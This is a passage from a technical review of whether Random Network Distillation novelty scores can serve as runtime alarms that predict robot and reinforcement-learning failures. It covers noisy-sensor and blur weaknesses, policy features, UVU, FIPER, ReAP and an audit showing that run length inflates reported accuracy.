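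A score computed from raw pixels gives no extra weight to important objects. Dimming changes every pixel a little, while the cable changes only a few. A pretrained model can ignore the dimming if it learned to in training, but it keeps the distinctions that mattered in that training, such as the difference between a horse and a wall, and these may not include the angle of a stack of boxes.

Random features can be informative, at least for images. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so its outputs reflect edges and textures even when the weights are random. Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Blurring*, tested how much a classifier could learn from such features on CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10% right. A single linear layer on top of 15 random layers got 36.6%, and a larger classifier on the same features got 86.6%. The larger classifier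 did slightly worse, at 83.8%, on the corresponding layers of a trained RND predictor. Random features were less useful at greater depth. After 27 random layers, the linear layer got 24.5% and the larger classifier got 66.4%.

A list of joint angles has no such spatial layout. A random network mixes the numbers, and after whitening, nothing makes it respond more to a small error at the hip than to a large one at the wrist, even if only the hip error makes a robot fall. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (2023) offers some indirect evidence. It describes a method for reaching unfamiliar goals after learning from a fixed dataset. Replacing the method's ensemble with RND lowered average success on those goals from 67.9% to 66.0%, and the paper suggests that vector inputs may be the reason. But the gap is small, and Nikulin and colleagues got good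 separation from RND on body measurements, so RND's weakness on vector inputs is at most a tendency.

The random target network's starting weights matter too. They never change, so they determine how strongly the network responds to each difference between inputs. Pecháč and colleagues list the need to initialise this network properly as the other serious drawback of RND, alongside the fading signal.

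### Noisy televisions and noisy sensors

The noisy-TV problem is the best-known case of a novelty score responding to something irrelevant. OpenAI demonstrated it by placing an agent in a maze with a television that played random channels. A deployment alarm based on errors in predicting the next observation could keep sounding while a robot faced a flickering screen.

One defence against random changes is to predict only features that the agent can influence. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) explains that this fails if the agent has a remote control for the source of randomness, because its own actions then cause the random changes.

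RND avoids this form of the problem because it never predicts the next observation. Suppose the television switches at random among 20 still pictures. A network that predicts the next picture will keep making errors however long it trains. An RND predictor only has to learn the target's output for each of the 20 pictures, and after that its error is low whichever one appears.

Static is different because every frame is new. The Gaussian-process picture from the wide-network theory gives a rough idea of what happens. Suppose the target's outputs on any two frames of static have a correlation of s. After training on N such frames, the variance that remains at the next one is

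1 − N s² / (1 + (N − 1)s)

At s = 0.9, this is 0.19 after one frame and 0.11 after ten, but it never falls below 1 − s, which is 0.10. The predictor learns what all frames of static have in common but not the details of the next one. A real predictor can do better with enough data, because some frames of static are more alike than others. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that agents using uncertainty-based bonuses eventually escape noisy televisions, but only after a lot of experience.

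If an agent's camera was already noisy in training, even familiar scenes have scores near the noise floor, and a hazard that adds only a little to the score may be hard to distinguish from normal variation. If the noise starts after deployment, the score rises at every step. The resulting alarm is useful if the noise impairs the policy, but the score could rise just as much for static on a wall display that doesn't affect the policy.

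Exploration researchers have proposed several remedies, but they are poorly suited to alarms. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network to predict both the next observation and its variance, then subtract the predicted variance from the squared error. For a pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error and variance are both 0.25, so the bonus is zero. In grids of rooms where the agent controlled a noisy television, it explored widely with this correction but not without it. But the subtraction would also cancel the warning about a pedestrian who steps into the road at random half the time, because that variance is predictable too.

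*Beyond Noisy-TVs* rewards improvement in a model's predictions, since a model cannot learn to predict pure noise. A model that is frozen after deployment doesn't improve, so this score would be zero everywhere. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) defines novelty by how hard an observation is to reach from those the agent remembers. Changing the channel on a TV takes one action, so the new picture doesn't count as novel. Driving off a loading dock may also take one action, in which case it wouldn't count as novel either.

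### Blurred images look familiar

Choi and Chung found a more serious weakness, because blurring images lowered their average novelty score when it should have raised it. They trained RND on CIFAR-10 and blurred the test photographs. To do this, they split each 32-by-32-pixel colour channel into at most 32 simple patterns and removed the 28 weakest, leaving at most four. Throughout training, RND's average error, which serves as its novelty score, was lower on the blurred photographs than on the originals.

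Condensation on a robot's camera, or a loss of focus, could similarly lower the novelty score while removing detail the policy needs.

RND also failed to flag some entirely different images. Choi and Chung set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar images that the detector flagged. The table compares plain RND with SVD-RND, their modified version.

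| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Flagged by RND | Flagged by SVD-RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.8% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 92.6% |
| LSUN (scenes) | CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 62.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | CIFAR-10 | 23.1% | 89.7% |

A detector that flagged images at random would catch 5%, so RND did worse than chance on house numbers. Ciosek and colleagues had reported better results with random targets on a similar test. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, and neither isolates the cause of the difference.

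SVD-RND uses two random targets. The predictor learns to match the first on ordinary images and the second on blurred copies, but the score is always the squared difference between the predictor's output and the first target's. Suppose the first target outputs 1 on a blurred image and the second outputs −1. The predictor has learned to output −1 for that image, so the score is (−1 − 1)² = 4 instead of nearly zero.

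Choi and Chung chose the amount of blur using examples of unfamiliar images, which the designer of an alarm may not have. They also tried a rule that doesn't need such examples. With four levels of blur set by this rule, the detector trained on CIFAR-10 still flagged 94% to 96% of images from each of three unfamiliar datasets.

Training the detector to respond to one kind of change can make it less sensitive to others. When Choi and Chung used low-contrast copies instead of blurred ones, the share of house-number images flagged rose from 0.8% to 46.8%, but the share of LSUN scenes flagged fell from 76.2% to zero. A designer who adds blurred copies is deciding that sharpness matters, much as grouping states by room means deciding to ignore position within the room.

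### Policy features compared with raw inputs

Policy features can leave out irrelevant detail without anyone listing it in advance. If the floor often changed colour in training and this never affected the reward, the policy may have learned features that barely respond to floor colour. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* argues that anomalies in these features indicate failure better than anomalies in raw observations. Its method, FIPER, reuses the policy's feature extractor, so it can also train its RND networks on a small dataset.

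A policy can't determine in advance which details will matter, so it may learn to ignore important ones. Suppose the only shiny patches on the floor during training were reflections of the lamps, and the policy learned to ignore them. A pool of oil then looks like another reflection, and the policy drives into it. The alarm doesn't go off because it receives the same features. It fails in the same situation as the policy, which defeats much of the purpose of having a separate alarm.

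A hazard unlike anything in training may be easier to detect because the policy never learned to suppress it, so the weights that respond to it may still be close to their random starting values. Harmless new details can affect the score for the same reason. Selby and Staley's monitor, for example, used policy features and still reacted to a new background colour.

*Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* compares the two inputs most directly. In its point-mass task, one pair of RND networks received positions and speeds over five time steps, and another received the features that the trained controller extracted from the same data. The tests then started the controller from a grid of positions extending well beyond the training area.

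Training experience was densest near the goal, thinner around the starting positions and absent outside the training area. The RND score on policy features followed this pattern, rising with distance from the goal, but the score on raw inputs did not. This supports using policy features, though the only evidence is maps from one simple task. The mass met no obstacles or hazards, so the test could not show whether the features had left out information about a danger.

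The paper still judged RND unsuitable as a reliability measure, partly because an unfamiliar state can score low by chance.

### Scores tied to future reward

Another approach is to tie the score to what the agent expects to gain. In *Curiosity-Bottleneck*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot on a crowded street it knows well. The strangers are new but the location isn't, and the robot's score should depend on the location. Kim and colleagues note that RND has no mechanism for prioritizing task-relevant information.

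Their method compresses each observation into a short code. Training penalises the network for storing information in the code, but also requires the code to predict the return. The network therefore has an incentive to drop the strangers' faces and keep the location. Each number in the code is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and its contribution to the novelty score is

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

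A number in the code that stores nothing about the observation has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and adds zero to the score. One with μ = 3 and σ = 0.1 adds about 6.3. Common observations tend to get short codes and rare ones longer codes, so the score is highest for observations that are both rare and relevant to the reward.

This works only once the agent has found rewards. Before that, every return is zero, so the code has nothing to predict and the score responds to any novelty. Like policy features, the code may also contain nothing about a hazard that never affected the return in training. Kim and colleagues report that the score stayed accurate despite visual distractions in image tests, a grid world and three Atari games, but they tested it as an exploration bonus.

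Ordinary RND scores only the current input, but a familiar state can lead to unfamiliar ones. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede et al., 2025) presents UVU, a method that measures uncertainty about the whole future return of a given policy.

Like RND, UVU has a fixed random network g and a trained network u, and its score is the squared difference between them. Both take a state, an action and a code that identifies the policy or task. But u never trains directly on g's outputs. The training code invents a reward for each recorded step,

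r = g(s,a) − γ g(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there and γ is the discount. It then trains u to predict the return from these invented rewards, by moving u(s,a) towards r + γu(s′,a′). The network g is itself a correct prediction of that return. If the data cover everything the policy will do, u should therefore end up equal to g, and the score falls to zero.

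If the policy leaves the data, the error spreads backwards. Let e be the difference u − g. When training has converged, substituting the invented reward gives

e(s,a) = γ e(s′,a′)

Zanger and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states, using γ = 0.7. The data contain only action a, but the policy takes action b in the third state. Suppose the untrained error for b is 1. The error is then 0.7 one step earlier and 0.49 two steps earlier, so the scores, which are squared errors, are 1, 0.49 and about 0.24. A well-trained RND predictor would score the first two steps near zero, because both are in the data. UVU's score is above zero two steps before the agent takes the unfamiliar action, which would leave time to respond to an alarm.

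They also prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half of UVU's expected score equals the variance of an ensemble of networks trained to predict the real return. This extends the equivalence between RND and ensembles from single predictions to long-term returns.

The experiment closely resembles a decision an alarm might be used to make before a task begins. An agent in a small grid has to open a door of a given colour, and earns 1 point each time it does so within 50 steps. It learned from recordings of a policy that was expert when the door was on the south or west wall but followed a fixed random network when the door was on the north or east wall. At the start of each test episode, the agent rejected four of six colours, then had to attempt one of the remaining two. It rejected the colours with the highest uncertainty, except in the random baseline. The table gives the average return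 on the smallest and largest grids.

| Basis for rejecting tasks | Smallest grid | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Standard RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with predicted future novelty and a correction for untried actions | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 networks | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 35 networks | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Standard RND did worse than random choice on all six grid sizes, which suggests that it tended to reject tasks the agent could do. The recordings contained most combinations of grid and colour, including ones the recorded policy handled badly, so familiarity was a weak sign of competence. The standard set-up also calculates RND scores only for recorded actions, not for untried ones the agent might choose. Correcting this improved the results greatly, so the failure came from how the agent used RND as well as from the random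 target. UVU, with a single model, matched the ensemble of 35.

These results come from a simple grid described by 35 numbers, and the researchers tuned every method on the largest version. UVU's random network responds to the appearance of the state rather than the real reward, so an irrelevant feature such as a newly painted floor could still raise the score. UVU also measures uncertainty about the return rather than whether the return is low, so it would still miss familiar dangers. An alarm would have to check the predicted return as well, and this would reveal a familiar collision only if the reward had penalised it.

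## Whether novelty alarms predict failures

The best evidence on whether RND predicts failures comes from robotics. Each run, or attempt at a task, ends in success or failure, so researchers can count the failures an alarm caught and the successes it would have interrupted. But these robots learned by imitating demonstrations, without any exploration bonus, so the results apply to RND as a method and not to a network left over from exploration.

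### How FIPER raises an alarm

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* provides the most detailed test. RND is one half of its failure predictor, FIPER. Its robots use generative policies, which sample actions from a learned distribution. The policy plans a chunk of 8 or 16 actions, carries out the first 4 or 8, then plans again.

FIPER's first signal is an RND score calculated from policy features. The predictor trains only on successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The paper reports that policy features worked significantly better than raw camera images, but gives no numbers for the comparison. FIPER adds up the scores from recent planning steps, because a policy can often handle one odd observation but is likely to fail after a long series of them.

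The second signal measures how undecided the policy is. At each planning step, FIPER draws between 30 and 256 chunks for the same observation. It divides the positions the robot might move to into cells and finds the share p of the samples that falls in each cell. For each future step,

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all cells)

FIPER adds up these entropies over the chunk and then over recent planning steps. Suppose a robot can go around a cup on the left or the right. If half the samples fall in one cell on the left and half in one cell on the right, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the two cells are. If the samples spread evenly over eight cells, the entropy is 3 bits. Variance would be a worse measure here because it would be high for a clear choice between two distant routes.

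FIPER predicts failure only when its measures of situation novelty and action uncertainty both exceed their thresholds at the same step. It should therefore not raise an alarm when the policy is certain of its actions in a new situation or uncertain in a familiar one.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

FIPER, like FAIL-Detect, sets its thresholds by conformal prediction, which ranks past scores. Suppose engineers record the highest score from each of 50 successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. With the threshold at the 46th lowest recorded score, the new run sets off the alarm only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%.

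In general, to keep the false-alarm rate at or below δ with M recorded runs, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 10 runs and δ = 10%, k is 10, so the threshold is the highest recorded score. With δ = 5%, k would be 11, but there are only 10 scores. Ten runs therefore cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or 9.1%. The paper averages its results over ten values of δ from 1% to 10%, but on its two real tasks this rule can support only δ = 10%.

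FIPER's guarantee limits false alarms on successful runs in familiar conditions, but not false alarms caused by harmless novelty. It also does not limit missed failures, since an alarm that never sounded would satisfy it. Limiting missed failures would require examples of failure, and FIPER is designed to work without them.

Requiring both signals preserves the guarantee, because the combined alarm can't sound unless each signal crosses its threshold. The guarantee also requires training the RND predictor and setting the threshold on separate runs, but the experiments used the same runs for both. A predictor tends to have lower errors on runs it has trained on than on new ones, so the threshold may be too low.

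The paper compares three kinds of threshold. The first is constant throughout the run, as in the example above. The second adds a margin to the average score at each step, with the margin chosen so that the limit applies to the whole run. The third, called time-varying, sets a limit separately for each step and has no guarantee for the run as a whole. If each step had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 65% of ten-step runs would have at least one. The true figure would be lower because scores at neighbouring steps are related. FIPER's main results use the time-varying threshold.

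### Results on five tasks

The tests covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table). To cause failures, the researchers changed conditions such as the size of the blocks, the shape of the T and the starting position of the rope.

The table gives averages over the five tasks. Alarm time is when the alarm sounded in the failures it caught, as a fraction of the maximum run length. The flow score comes from FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues' robot monitor.

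| Alarm | Balanced accuracy | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND alone | 0.67 | 89% | 45% | 0.18 |
| Action uncertainty alone | 0.74 | 92% | 56% | 0.25 |
| FIPER (both) | 0.78 | 92% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Flow score | 0.69 | 55% | 84% | 0.35 |

RND alone gave the earliest warnings in the table but would have interrupted more than half of the successful runs. Adding the second signal reduced the false alarms without lowering the share of failures caught, but it delayed the warnings. In a task with a limit of 100 steps, the average warning would come at step 30 instead of step 18.

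Measuring speed alone would favor a detector that sounds constantly, so the paper combines accuracy and speed in one measure, time-weighted accuracy. A detected failure counts for less the later the alarm sounds. An alarm that always sounds at the first step scores 0.5, as does one that never sounds. RND alone scored 0.59 and FIPER scored 0.65.

FIPER still raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. If one run in ten failed, only about 23% of its alarms would occur in runs that failed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated, for other robot tasks, the false-alarm rate above which alarms waste more time than they save. FIPER's rate is more than ten times that threshold.

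The next table shows what happened when the alarm required both signals and when either one was enough.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Time-varying | 91% | 65% |
| Either signal | Time-varying | 100% | 5% |
| Both signals | Constant | 59% | 87% |
| Either signal | Constant | 93% | 43% |

With time-varying thresholds, 95 of every 100 successful runs set off at least one signal at some point, but only 35 set off both at once. In the other 60, the robot met something unfamiliar or hesitated and still succeeded, so either signal alone is weak evidence of failure at these thresholds. The table doesn't show how many of the 60 involved novelty and how many involved hesitation.

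### How much of the error is benign novelty?

The paper's success rates allow a direct test of the four-case argument, in which novelty and danger are separate properties of a situation. In the sorting task, the robot succeeded in 171 of 300 runs with altered blocks or boxes and in 89 of 100 runs without changes. An alarm that sounded in every altered run and no others would have caught 129 of the 140 failures (92%) but left only 89 of the 260 successes alone (34%). Its balanced accuracy would have been 0.63. The same calculation for the other simulated tasks gives these figures:

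| Task | Alarm in every altered run | RND alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

An alarm that perfectly identified the altered runs would therefore have predicted failure only slightly better than chance. RND alone was near chance on the sorting and T-pushing tasks, and did no better than this hypothetical alarm on either.

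RND did better on the stacking task. A run can begin in familiar conditions and still reach an unfamiliar state, such as when the robot drops a block. A predictor trained only on successful runs can flag that state, but the imaginary alarm can't. Across the simulated tasks, average RND scores were higher for failures in unaltered conditions than for successes in altered ones. This supports using RND on policy features from successful runs, although the two groups' scores may still overlap too much for a threshold to separate them.

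Benign novelty doesn't explain all of RND's false alarms. In the T-pushing task, about 104 test runs succeeded, 60 with the usual T and 44 with an altered one. RND alone flagged 69% of these, or about 72 runs. Even if it flagged all 44 runs with an altered T, it must have flagged at least 28 of the 60 with the usual one, nearly half. Its constant threshold should have kept that share between 1% and 10%. The rate may be so high partly because the same runs were used for training and calibration. The paper suggests that separate runs, and more of them, could bring false alarms closer to the target.

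### Comparisons with other detectors

Xu and colleagues found their flow score the best overall in tests where it used observations alone, while RND received the two latest observations and the robot's planned actions. In the FIPER experiments, the flow score and RND on policy features had similar balanced accuracy (0.69 and 0.67), but the flow score mainly erred by missing failures (45% of them), while RND mainly erred by interrupting successful runs (55% of them). A third RND variant, which estimates the reliability of the planned actions, had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 and caught only 43% of failures. The choice of input and threshold can therefore matter as much as the choice between RND and a density model.

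In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train their monitor on failures as well as successes. One network estimates the current risk from camera images. A second predicts how the planned actions will change the first network's internal representation, and the first network then estimates the risk from that prediction. The alarm sounds if either the current or the predicted risk is too high. Nobody has to mark the moment when a failed run went wrong, because the training target rises from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end.

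The researchers compared this monitor with RND trained only on successful runs. The table shows the balanced accuracy of four methods on three real tasks, with 40 test runs for each.

| Task | RND | Flow score | FIPER | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Stacking plates | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Picking up cubes | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

ReAP did better than RND on all three tasks, but the samples were small. The plate-stacking policy succeeded about 75% of the time, so its test set would contain about ten failures, and catching one more would raise balanced accuracy by 0.05. FIPER's result on the cloth task shows that adding action uncertainty to RND doesn't always help. It can also be slow. On the same hardware, RND added about 16 milliseconds to the policy's own 67, while FIPER added about 158 because it samples many action chunks.

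In simulation, how well RND predicted failure depended on the robot policy. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.585 with Fast-WAM, barely better than chance, to 0.874 with π0. The π0 score was the highest of any method tested on that policy, slightly above ReAP's 0.865. ReAP scored 0.779 with Fast-WAM.

A monitor trained on failures may be less accurate when the task changes. Liu and colleagues trained monitors on seven tasks and tested them on three others, after setting new thresholds for those three. Balanced accuracy was 0.677 for ReAP, which learns from examples of failure, and 0.661 for RND. This difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. On the tasks used for training, with the same policy, ReAP scored 0.770 and RND scored 0.715, so most of the advantage ReAP gained from failure examples disappeared on new tasks.

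### Credit for long runs

Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, which gives any alarm more chances to sound during a failure. Suppose a score is pure noise, with no information about the robot, and crosses its threshold on a random 1% of steps. It will set off the alarm in 26% of successful runs lasting 30 steps and in 63% of failed runs lasting 100 steps, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.69.

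In their *EgoOddball* audit, Li and colleagues calculate how well a clock could do from the lengths of the runs alone. An alarm that sounds at a fixed step has a balanced accuracy of at most

½(1 + D)

where D is the largest gap, at any step, between the share of successful runs that have ended and the share of failed runs that have ended. If 95% of successes have ended by step 30 and no failures have, an alarm just after that step catches every failure and interrupts 5% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.975. The limit was at least 0.76 in 21 of the 25 sets of robot runs they examined.

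They also tested the cause directly with 816 new simulated runs of a single policy. When every run continued to the time limit, a clock with a calibrated threshold had a balanced accuracy of 0.500. When they ended the same runs at the moment of success, the balanced accuracy rose to 0.965.

The audit covers all five of FIPER's tasks, so it affects FIPER's RND results. The next table compares balanced accuracy over full runs with FIPER's accuracy at a quarter of the maximum length. The quarter-length test includes only runs still in progress and counts only alarms raised by then, so a detector that used only elapsed time would score exactly 0.5.

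| Task | RND alone, full run | FIPER, full run | Clock, full run | FIPER, quarter length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pushing a T | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Folding a pretzel | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 | Too few runs |

RND alone was no better than the clock on four of the five tasks. That doesn't mean RND was acting as a clock, because its alarms came early, while the clock's came after most successful runs had ended. On time-weighted accuracy, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER. But the comparison does mean that high balanced accuracy over full runs is poor evidence that a detector is responding to something going wrong.

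At the quarter mark, RND alone scored 0.575 on the sorting task and 0.650 on the stacking task, at least as high as FIPER on both. FIPER's advantage over RND on full runs had not yet appeared on those tasks. The scores may be low partly because many failures hadn't begun. A robot that drops a block halfway through a run may show no sign of trouble a quarter of the way in.

FIPER sums scores over a sliding window, and its main results use windows of 25 and 50 planning steps. T-pushing runs last at most 38 steps and chair-pushing runs at most 22, so on those tasks the 50-step window never drops an old score and the sum keeps growing throughout the run. The time-varying threshold limits the effect of this growth by comparing each sum with sums from the same point in successful runs.

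The FIPER paper chose the windows and thresholds for every method by their results on the test runs. When Li and colleagues chose FIPER's windows and thresholds on half of the test runs and measured its performance on the other half, its time-weighted accuracy fell by an average of 0.04. FIPER had outperformed RND alone by 0.06, so the drop is a large part of its lead, though the same correction might lower RND's score too.

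The audit couldn't include FAIL-Detect because FAIL-Detect's developers released no runs. It also didn't cover ReAP, some of whose tests use LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks. The audit examined a different collection of LIBERO-10 runs, in which every failure reached the time limit and no success did. If ReAP's runs ended the same way, their lengths may have inflated RND's balanced accuracy on those tasks.

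### What novelty adds to other signals

A novelty score may predict failure only because it reflects something the robot could measure more directly, such as an arm in the wrong position. Li and colleagues tested this with a nearest-neighbour score, based on the distance between the current camera image and the closest images from successful runs. This score measures novelty relative to successful runs in a similar way to RND.

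In the 816 simulated runs, the score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.731 among runs still in progress at the quarter mark. A later experiment with 1,248 new runs on two tasks compared two monitors trained on labelled successes and failures. One used the task, elapsed time, the robot's state and its past actions, and the other also used image novelty. Adding novelty raised the AUROC by 0.0035 (95% interval 0.0007 to 0.0062), below the 0.02 increase that the researchers had decided beforehand would be useful in practice. The robot's past actions depended on its camera images, so the first monitor had indirect access to some of the visual information.

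A second experiment separated novelty from failure by editing the recordings of 20 real chair-pushing runs. The robot never saw the edited images, so no increase in novelty from the edits could have affected the outcomes.

| Edit to the images | Average novelty | AUROC for predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 0.94 |
| Brightness reduced to 30% | 0.092 | 0.77 |
| Strong blur | 0.240 | 0.47 |
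| Black square over a quarter of the image | 0.433 | 0.33 |

The score became worse at predicting failure as the images became less familiar. With the black square, successful runs tended to score higher than failed ones. Blur raised this score, whereas Choi and Chung found that it lowered the RND score. In both cases, a camera fault could make the alarm less reliable. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 20 runs.

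### Evidence from reinforcement-learning agents

There is much less evidence about agents trained by reinforcement learning. Haider and colleagues' robot arm learned this way, but none of their detectors was an exploration bonus. Selby and Staley used RND but did not report how often it caught a failure. *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* compared RND scores with a trained controller's performance, but only on a point-mass task. The closest result for state density comes from Mittag and colleagues, who tested detection of injected faults rather than task failures.

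FIPER's results on robots that imitate demonstrations may not carry over to agents that learn by trial and error. Demonstrations mostly show a task done correctly, so states unfamiliar to an imitating robot are often ones where something has gone wrong. An agent that learns by trial and error also becomes familiar with its own mistakes. For those mistakes to register as novel, its designers would have to train a new predictor only on its successful runs.

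The action-uncertainty signal may be high even in states that a trained policy handles well, because many reinforcement-learning algorithms reward the policy for keeping its actions varied. Calibration would raise the threshold to allow for this, but a higher threshold could miss real uncertainty.

Some reinforcement-learning tasks don't have a clear point of failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* gives the example of a walking robot that has to follow a target speed. The robot's designers would first have to decide how far, and for how long, it may stray from that speed before the run counts as a failure.
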